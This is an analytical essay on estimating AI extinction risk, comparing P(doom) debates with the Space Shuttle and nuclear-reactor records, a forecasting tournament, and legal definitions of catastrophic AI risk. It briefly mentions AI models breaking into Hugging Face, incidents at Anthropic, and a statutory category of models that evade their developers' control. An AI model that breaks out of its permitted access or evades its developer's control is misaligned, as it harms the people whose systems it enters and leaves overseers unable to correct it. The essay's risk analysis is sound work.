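Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepted that AI is dangerous and that researchers should warn people, but thought they should do it without numbers. When most people hear "10%" from a head of alignment science, they assume he has something like an epidemiologist's data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology, but Hubinger had none of these.

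Describing risk only in words also has problems. Harford (2026) recalls in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often make forecasts too vague for anyone to hold them to account. Tetlock's remedy was to insist on a measurable outcome and a deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people understand the same number differently with the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Her number was still useful, because if she had said only that she was optimistic, few listeners would have guessed that she meant about a one-in-seven chance of doom.

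Harford had a different worry, that even a correct probability might not help anyone decide what to do. He describes planners at a mainframe computer maker who forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast could have been useless, because they hadn't considered that people would get that power from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a probability of extinction alone whether to guard laboratories, power grids or the AI companies' own servers, so it also needs the scenarios behind the number.

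Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, considers the danger itself undefined. He calculates risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. Everybody is exposed here, but "AI" is not a hazard in the way a flood of a certain height is. He also asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction, a question that also applies to the wording of the 2023 survey.

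Even some people who find the figure reasonable doubt its precision. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling". A gut feeling can be the best summary of what an informed person believes, but it gives others little reason to share that belief.

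Gowers answered the critics more by describing how his own dismissal of the risk had failed than by defending any probability. He had avoided the subject, partly because he feared that taking it seriously would oblige him to act. When he read the arguments, he found that his objections were the ones everybody thinks of first and that the other side had replied to them long ago. He now thinks that anyone who dismisses the risk should at least know those replies and have answers to them.

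Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called estimates of annihilation useless and suggested that working at AI companies distorts employees' judgment. He takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously but considers the probability of extinction too low to be worth discussing. A reader replied that the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, already showed a substantial danger of losing control. Lambert's view that the probability is too low to discuss is itself an estimate, but neither he nor the reader gave a figure, so it is hard to tell how far apart they are.

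### Deciding without stating a number

Defenders of probabilities often argue that a government official who declines to name a figure still has to approve or reject each precaution, and that her choice makes sense only at some probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs the United States $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so the precaution is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 33,000. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the precaution would achieve less.

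This reply is correct, but it proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Her refusal shows only an upper limit on the probability she assigns, and that limit depends on how well she expects the precaution to work. She might also have refused because she thought the policy was illegitimate. Every decision implies a probability, but that does not show that Hubinger's figure, or anyone else's, is a good one.

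An official deciding on a precaution also needs to know the risk with it and the risk without it, which few surveys measure. A forecaster's single figure may already allow for precautions she expects people to take. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with asteroids. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any asteroid heading for the Earth, they would put the chance of an impact near zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect asteroids. An analyst can calculate the asteroid risk as if people did nothing, but the reader argued that AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful.

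A modest way forward is to forecast smaller disasters, because people would survive to check the forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI causes the largest of these disasters below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If the smaller losses occur much sooner or later than predicted, that will be some evidence about the larger ones, though weaker evidence about a catastrophe that comes without warning.

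### Using a set of probabilities

Someone who finds any single probability arbitrary can instead hold a set of probabilities, known as an imprecise probability, and claim only that the evidence rules out every figure outside the set. This differs from being unsure which figure is right and giving each one a weight, because the weighted average would be a single probability again, and the person has no grounds for choosing the weights either.

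A hypothetical minister has to decide whether to delay a new generation of AI systems for safety work. She thinks the chance of extinction is between 0.1% and 10% and won't narrow the range. The delay would cut that risk by a tenth, whatever its size, but it would also hold back medical advances that would have saved 50 million people. The expected deaths, based on her range, are as follows.

| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
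|---|---|---|
| No delay | 8.2 million | 820 million |
| Delay | 57.4 million | 788 million |

With a single probability, she could compare the two rows and choose. The delay saves lives if the risk is above 6.1% and causes more deaths if it is below. Her range includes values on both sides of 6.1%, so she needs another rule to decide, and reasonable rules lead to different choices.

Under one rule, an option is preferable only if it is better at every probability in the range. Neither option meets that test, since delaying is better if the risk is 10% and not delaying is better if it is 0.1%. The cautious rule from the debate over worst cases is to choose the option whose highest expected death toll is lower. This favors the delay, at 788 million deaths compared with 820 million without it. A third rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, meaning the most additional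 expected deaths it could bring compared with the other option. Delaying would bring 49 million more if the risk is 0.1%, while not delaying would bring 32 million more if it is 10%, so this rule favors not delaying.

The three rules do give the same answer for precautions that cause little harm. If the delay caused fewer than 820,000 deaths, it would be better at both ends of the range and would satisfy all three. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of roughly this kind, which fit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Protecting power grids from hackers might qualify, because it would also help against human criminals.

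But if a policy must help even when the risk is negligible, the lowest estimate is enough to rule out any precaution whose only benefit is preventing extinction. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be good on balance if the risk is high. Under that requirement, the highest estimate would be enough to rule out building more powerful AI. The outcome then depends on whether building the systems or restricting them needs justifying. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever would limit people's freedom. Someone who thinks companies need a justification for exposing eight billion people to a danger those people never accepted would put it on the builders, and could hold the same range of probabilities.

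## Whether people who reason from past harms understate new dangers

People who fear extinction by AI often accuse their critics of judging the technology by the harm it has done so far. They argue that this reasoning understates a new danger until it causes harm, as managers and regulators did with earlier technologies. Spaceflight, nuclear power and forecasting offer a test of this claim, because in each field people stated probabilities before events showed how accurate those probabilities were.

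### How experience hides rare events

Suppose a kind of factory has a 1% chance of exploding each year. An engineer who works at one for 20 years has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of never seeing an explosion. If she sees none and judges only by her own career, she will think the danger is close to zero.

If 1,000 engineers work at separate factories, each with a 1% annual risk of an explosion, about 818 will see no explosion in 20 years. Another 165 will see one and may put the risk at 5% a year, which is five times too high, and the remaining 17 will see more than one. The average of all their estimates is 1%. Counting past harms is therefore accurate on average, but most people who count only what they have seen themselves will underestimate the risk. They can correct this by pooling their records, unless they all work at the same factory. In that case, there is an 82% chance that all 1,000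 will see no explosion and underestimate the risk.

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) produced this effect within minutes. They offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. Half of the students read these odds. The others had two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and could press each as often as they liked to see its results before choosing. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed buttons. A typical student pressed only about 15 times in total, and someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

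The students who read the odds may have judged no better. The gamble's expected loss was 3.2 points, only slightly worse than 3, and people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read about them. In another problem, 64% of those who read the odds preferred a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points to a 25% chance of winning 3, compared with 12% of those who had sampled. People may therefore underrate a rare AI disaster if they know AI only through ten safe years, or overrate it if they know the disaster only from written scenarios.

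Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that people often take a near miss as a sign of safety, even though it reveals a danger without causing the harm. In their first experiment, participants, some of whom worked for NASA, judged a manager who had made questionable decisions on a space mission. They rated him about as well when the mission escaped failure by luck as when it succeeded without a near miss, and much worse when it failed, although his decisions were the same each time. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a damaging storm was possible. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive it.

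### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle completed 24 flights before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

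Both groups underestimated the risk. After the last Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA analysts used 30 years of experience to calculate what the risk had been at each stage of the program. According to a Florida Today report quoted by collectSPACE, they put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. The published analysis gives 1 in 12 for the very first flight. On these figures, the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of about ten and the managers' by a factor of about 10,000.

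The hindsight figures also come from a model, and they may be somewhat high. If the risk had been 1 in 10 on every flight, the Shuttle would have had only an 8% chance of completing 24 flights safely. But even a true risk of 1 in 50 would mean the managers' figure was 2,000 times too low.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, removed from the hindsight model what NASA had learned from the loss of *Challenger* and, in 2003, of *Columbia*, to estimate what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have found at the time. Just before the *Challenger* flight, a careful assessor would have reported a risk of roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the true risk. Dangers that nobody could have been expected to see therefore explain a factor of five in the managers' error, leaving a further factor of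 2,000 unexplained.

NASA reached its figure of 1 in 100,000 by engineering judgment, not by counting past harms. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reported this, and that the agency's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress in March 1986 that the figure was a "design objective". Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, add that NASA made outside analysts use its own experts' opinions as data, including the opinion, unsupported by any formal analysis, that a booster rocket would fail once in 100,000 flights. The Shuttle's own record could not support that rate either, because by the usual 5% test, 24 safe flights rule out only risks above about 12% per flight.

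Past flights did mislead NASA in another way. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several missions, and officials took their safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the seal's radius. A test seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam and calling the bridge three times as strong as it needs to be. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

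This is the near-miss error that Dillon and Tinsley later found in their experiments. An analyst who treated the same events as precursors would have been alarmed. The Los Angeles Times' *Troubled Flights Ahead for U.S. Space Program* counted four close calls in 25 firings before *Challenger*, including two engine shutdowns and a booster nozzle that almost burned through. At that rate, the risk could be as low as 1 in 100,000 only if one such close call in 16,000 ended in disaster. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Stan Kaplan, who co-wrote the triplet definition, which showed that a Bayesian calculation from the near misses could have revealed a much higher risk before the accident.

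### What other rockets had already shown

Some people did estimate the risk from past failures. In February 1986 The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster* described a 1983 report for the US Air Force in which Teledyne Energy Systems estimated that a booster would fail once in every 35 Shuttle launches. Teledyne used the "historically documented failure rates" of solid-fuel rockets in Air Force, Navy and NASA missile programs. The Crimson does not name the analyst, but Benjamin and colleagues attribute the same figure to Weatherwax, so the estimate is almost certainly his.

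Feynman reported a study with a similar result. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had examined nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the figure to just below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two boosters, which doubles the chance that one fails, so these last two figures become 1 in 25 and 1 in 50 per launch. Weatherwax's 1 in 35 lies between them.

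If the 1 in 35 estimate was right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 50%. Those flights, followed by a loss on the 25th, favor that estimate over the managers' by roughly 1,400 to 1. The people who reasoned from past harms came much closer than those who trusted the design of one rocket, provided they counted the harms of rockets in general.

Even a broad record needs interpretation. A federal panel that assessed Shuttle launches carrying plutonium looked at 1,903 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets and put the booster risk at 1 in 1,000, almost thirty times lower than Weatherwax's figure. One member testified that the panel "couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as NASA wanted. Silveira objected that old rockets lacked the Shuttle's safety margins. That was a fair reason to adjust the figure, but NASA had no evidence for changing it a thousandfold or more.

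Later work supports using a broad record of earlier rockets to judge new designs. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted the first and second flights of new American rockets since 1980, including only developers with at least five earlier successes. Of 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. That matches the hindsight figure for early Shuttle flights, although a "failure" here includes missions that went wrong without destroying the rocket. They explain that the usual risk assessment describes a mature rocket, after testing and early flights have exposed most design errors, and so understates the danger of the first few launches. They estimate that a new rocket needs ten successful flights before its failure probability falls to 1 in 75. The Space Review reports that American aviation and military authorities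 accept the first-flight record of other rockets as a basis for judging a new one.

NASA also learned less from successful flights than one might expect. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had identified what was driving it. The risk fell in steps, mostly after disasters. According to Benjamin and colleagues, changes after *Challenger* cut it by about 40%. It then rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the external tank and more debris began to strike the spacecraft.

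NASA lowered its estimates of shuttle risk in the years before it lost *Columbia*. According to the New York Times (2005), officials put the risk at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then lowered it to 1 in 145 and 1 in 161 as confidence returned and the agency made improvements. A NASA assessment in 1998 gave 1 in 234. Five years later, foam from the external tank destroyed *Columbia*. NASA had adopted probabilistic risk assessment by then, so the method did not prevent it from underestimating the risk. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism to models that cover broken parts but leave out human errors, the main root cause in their review of more than fifty failures and incidents.

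### Nuclear core melts

Nuclear engineers adopted such models earlier. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Every later count shows a higher rate, but the counts differ because analysts disagree about which accidents to include.

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four accidents: Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They exclude accidents at military and experimental reactors, such as Windscale in 1957 and Lucens in 1969. They count the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused them all. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, leaves out Dumfries but includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. He prefers to count Fukushima as three accidents, since each reactor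 also adds its own years to the total operating time. Benjamin and colleagues count only the three best-known accidents.

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years per melt | Rate compared with the 1975 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 5,000 | 4 times |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 3,700 | 5 times |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,500 | 8 times |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1,900 | 10 times |

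Benjamin and colleagues also reach a factor of ten from the accident record. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the world's first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years. They conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the prediction.

With so few accidents, chance could explain part of the gap. At the predicted rate, the world had about a 4% chance of three or more core melts in 15,000 reactor-years. The 1975 study also covered only American reactors, which had one core melt in about 3,700 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2011. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one was 17%, so the American record alone is only weak evidence against the study.

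The causes of the accidents are better evidence of what went wrong. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept operators from understanding what was happening, which the study had not allowed for when it estimated how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that risk models did not then cover. Benjamin and colleagues regard only Fukushima as an accident from a known risk. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's prediction, which suggests that its estimates for the scenarios it listed were reasonable but its list was too short.

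The 1975 Reactor Safety Study based its estimate on fault trees and event trees rather than past harms, because there had been hardly any. Lewis's 1984 estimate relied on a faulty record, since the melting at Three Mile Island had gone unnoticed, but the 1975 error was of the kind that a correction for model error is meant to cover.

Reactor manufacturers later published much lower figures. The French company Areva claimed about one core-damage accident per 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR design, and Indian officials claimed one per 10 million for Russian-built reactors at Kudankulam. Raju asked how probable such claims are, given the accidents so far. He began by treating all frequencies as equally likely, much as Laplace did, and updated on n accidents in T reactor-years. For a small claimed frequency λ, the probability that the true frequency is no higher is then about

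(λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For the EPR, λT is 0.0108, so at the claimed frequency we would expect about a hundredth of an accident in the world's 15,247 reactor-years. There were six, counting Fukushima as one accident. The formula gives a probability of 0.0108⁷ / 5,040, or about 3 in 10¹⁸. When Raju allowed for reactors steadily becoming safer, the probability rose to about 1 in 100 billion, which is still negligible.

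The calculation proves less than it seems to, because the accidents happened in older reactors and the manufacturers were describing new designs that they believed to be much safer. Areva's figure implies that the EPR is more than 500 times safer than the reactors in the record. Raju allows for progress but assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold, which practically rules out Areva's claim from the start. His result refutes the claim that reactors in general have been that safe, but a reader who trusts the new designs can reject his assumption.

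Raju offers better evidence in two examples of how such small numbers arise. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each independently had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 85 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. In the second example, which concerns a new design, Boeing estimated that the batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000.

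Clean safety records have also given false comfort about nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study called it "significant" that some 200 reactor-years had passed without a fuel melt, but a type of plant that averaged one melt every 2,000 reactor-years would have a 90% chance of running for 200 without one. In India, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission put the odds of an accident at "1-in-infinity", and the prime minister called the country's safety record impeccable. India had 394 reactor-years without a major accident when Raju wrote. If its reactors averaged one every 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would still be 67%.

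### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People could check the estimates for spacecraft and reactors only after these had flown or run. Forecasts of AI allow a more direct test. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers and others were superforecasters, who often start from the past frequency of similar events. They made predictions, debated them and could earn money for persuading others.

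According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

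Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. In a related survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. Experts' answers probably vary less with the format, as one of the institute's staff argued, but nobody had tested this in the tournament.

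By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports people's predictions about four AI tests: two sets of mathematics problems, an exam covering many school and university subjects, and a test of reading long texts.

| AI progress that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
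|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. This is the best evidence for the charge in any of the three fields, because the cautious forecasters were wrong about the technology in dispute. But all four results depend on how fast language models improve, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Winning a gold medal in mathematics also isn't a harm, so someone can underestimate how capable AI will become and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

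On other technologies, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts and were closer to the truth, though still too optimistic. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

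Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat the trend rule. As the institute points out, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so their success is weaker evidence for reasoning from the past than it seems. A rule that always predicts no disaster is right every year until the first one, so its record would look best in exactly the situation where reasoning from past harms is said to be most dangerous.

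The two rules can also lead to very different predictions. Someone who applies "no change" to deaths from AI would predict no extinction, while someone who applies "continue the trend" to AI's abilities would predict systems that can do things no earlier system could, with unknown consequences. A person who reasons from the past therefore has to decide which part of it to extend.

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, but it found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give distinctly higher or lower estimates than the least accurate.

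### Cases that people choose because disaster struck

*Challenger*, *Columbia*, Chernobyl and Fukushima are famous because they ended in disaster. If 100 technologies each have a correctly estimated 1% chance of a disaster, on average one will have a disaster. A historian who studies only that one will find that its engineers had called the disaster unlikely, and may conclude that they were complacent, even though all 100 estimates were right.

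A fair test has to include the technologies that turned out well. Cross and Vesely do this for rockets by counting every new model from experienced developers, not just the ones that exploded. Benjamin and colleagues include Delta, a rocket that engineers built from an earlier design after replacing its unreliable parts. In its early flights, Delta failed about as often as its known risks implied, so hidden dangers added almost nothing to its failure rate.

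People have also overstated risks. In 1974 prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the American government issued strict rules for laboratories, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the work. No outbreak followed. Regulators began to relax the rules within a few years, and the technique now produces most of the world's insulin.

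The precautions may have prevented some accidents, but laboratories stayed safe after regulators relaxed the precautions, so the hazard was evidently smaller than the most worried biologists had thought. That does not make the pause a mistake. A biologist who gave disaster a 1% chance would already have expected that it probably would not happen, so one good outcome cannot show that her estimate was too high.

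NASA also had a case of exaggerated risk, with an estimate specific enough to be proved wrong. NASA engineer Harry Jones (2021) recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that an assessment gave the Apollo program less than a 5% chance of success. Astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and every crew that flew came home. If each attempt had a 5% chance, the odds of a result that good would have been about one in ten million. Paté-Cornell and Dillon trace the error to cautious estimates. Analysts had entered a pessimistic failure rate for each part instead of an average one, and the pessimism compounded across parts. For example, if a spacecraft needs 100 parts to work and each has a 99.9% chance, it succeeds 90% of the time. If an analyst enters 97% for each part to be safe, the calculated chance of success drops to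 5%.

The overstatement led NASA's administrator to stop the agency from producing such figures, for fear that they "could do irreparable harm." Silveira still cited them in 1986 as a reason to distrust calculations. Jones blames the administrator's decision for the Shuttle's dangerous design, which had no crew escape system on operational flights. That is a lot to attribute to one decision, but it suggests that an inflated warning can leave people less protected later.

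*Using Bayesian Estimation to Quantify the Risks of Spaceflight* warns that raw counts may also overstate risk when trials are few, for instance just after *Challenger*, when one of 25 flights had been lost. But the hindsight analysis puts the risk on those flights even higher than one in 25.

These cases, together with the Shuttle and the reactors, support a narrower claim than the usual charge that people who reason from past harms understate new dangers. People understate a danger when they treat a short run of successes by one system as proof of safety, or when they trust a model whose list of accidents is incomplete. People who count failures across many similar systems tend to do better. That method is hard to apply to extinction by AI because nobody agrees on which systems are similar.

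### Whether AI developers reason this way

Nobody seems to have run experiments like Hertwig's or Dillon and Tinsley's on AI developers, so the evidence is indirect. The 2023 survey and Hubinger's warning show that many individual AI researchers do not take the absence of a past disaster to mean that the risk is zero.

But surveys of researchers may miss the problem. NASA's engineers estimated a risk a thousand times higher than its managers did, and the managers prevailed in decisions to launch. The views that matter are those of the people who approve the release of an AI system, and they rarely publish a probability.

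Anthropic's response to its 2026 incidents is a partial test. The company first gave these near misses a reassuring classification but withdrew it after investigating further, whereas NASA kept flying with eroded seals. One episode at one company, after the break-ins had become public, is little evidence of how developers treat near misses that outsiders never hear about.

The conditions in which developers work are more worrying. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early risk of several programs with the part of that risk that came from known causes.

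| Program | Early risk compared with risk from known causes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | About equal | Improved version of a proven rocket |
| Atlas | 3 times | New rocket, moderately strong time pressure |
| Space Shuttle | 5 times | New technology, with cost and schedule weighing at least as much as safety |
| Molniya and Soyuz | 10 times | New rocket, extreme time pressure |

They list features that tend to widen the gap, including new technology, designs that go beyond their makers' experience, complicated interactions between parts, and schedule pressure. Most of these apply to leading AI developers, which build systems larger than any before, do not fully understand how those systems work, and compete to release them first.

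It would still be wrong to multiply an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI by five. The factor applies to a detailed assessment of known faults in a machine, and no such assessment exists for this risk. Many estimates, including Carlsmith's, already try to allow for dangers that nobody has identified. Multiplying can also give impossible results, since an estimate of 30% would become 150%. The factor is more useful for narrower claims, such as a developer's calculation that its safeguards will let through one serious cyberattack in ten years. If the same factor applied to AI systems as to early Shuttles, the true rate would be one every two years.

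Feynman noticed a warning sign that outsiders could look for without knowing anyone's private estimate. NASA had gradually loosened its standards for approving flights, treating each safe return as a reason to accept the same fault again. When inspectors found cracks in the engines' turbine blades, for example, officials counted only a complete break as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI company would make the same mistake if it released a model with a fault that had held back an earlier one, and justified the release by pointing out that nothing had gone wrong since.

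## Setting limits on a risk that has never materialised

A company is less likely to talk itself into releasing a faulty model if someone has decided beforehand how much risk is too much. Lawmakers and AI developers have started to write such rules. The rules define risk in different ways, and none of the main rules sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### Definitions in law and company policy

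The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as a "combination" of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Act's first substantive amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed duties for many high-risk systems. The amendment did not change the definition of risk, which has the same wording in the European Commission's pre-amendment copy of *Article 3*.

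If "combination" means multiplication, this is an expected-value definition. But the Act contains no formula, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the Commission has not published a method of calculation either. A regulator could also weigh expected harm against a system's benefits and the cost of regulating it, or start with severity and estimate probabilities only for systems that could do grave harm. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act mixes these two approaches. For example, apart from some exceptions, it forbids police to identify people in public with live facial recognition, however small the probability of harm. Probability matters more in the ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people, which covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

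The Act uses a separate term, "systemic risk", for general-purpose models. It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has wide effects on the European market or on society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever somebody builds a more capable one. Under a literal reading, a model that could help people make a pathogen would stop posing a systemic risk once other models became sufficiently more capable, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

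California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, uses a threshold. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

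- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute sets no numerical threshold for "material". Because the definition covers only single incidents, it would exclude an AI system that gave fatal medical advice in thousands of separate conversations, however many people died.

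New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, as the New York State Senate's text of the amended law shows. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the version signed in December 2025 instead concerned "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendment that changed the definition, signed on March 27, 2026, also removed this prohibition. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

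The deleted prohibition was the closest either state had come to limiting the risk itself, though it used the word "unreasonable" instead of a number. Both laws now require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, in which the developers choose their own capability thresholds.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, built around capabilities. Each company names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and prescribes stricter safeguards for models that have them. Anthropic's thresholds have included the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

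OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and committed to reporting regularly on the overall risk from its models. This moves the policy from describing abilities towards describing risk, but it doesn't set a maximum probability.

| Rule | What it counts | Kind of definition |
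|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "risk" | Probability and severity, combined in an unstated way | Compatible with expected value |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Wide effects of the most advanced models' abilities | Capability-based |
| California and New York, "catastrophic risk" | Incidents with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Threshold |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Dangerous abilities | Capability-based |
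| OpenAI | Abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Capability-based, with a severity threshold |

None of these is a pure expected-value definition. Banerjee and Raju offer one, but theirs is an academic proposal that binds nobody.

### What a severity threshold leaves out

Suppose an AI system could cause either of two disasters. One would kill 100 people and has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year. The other would kill a billion and has a one-in-a-million chance each year.

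| | Smaller disaster | Larger disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 1 billion |
| Yearly probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Share of all expected deaths | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of the chance of passing 50 deaths | 99.99% | 0.01% |

A rule that counts any event with more than 50 deaths gives a total chance of about 1 in 100 a year, nearly all of it from the smaller disaster. If the developer can take only one precaution, following the rule would lead her to choose the wrong one. Halving the chance of the smaller disaster cuts the total from about 1% to 0.5% and prevents half an expected death a year. Eliminating the larger disaster cuts the total from 1.0001% to 1%, too small a change for an official to notice, but prevents 1,000 expected deaths a year.

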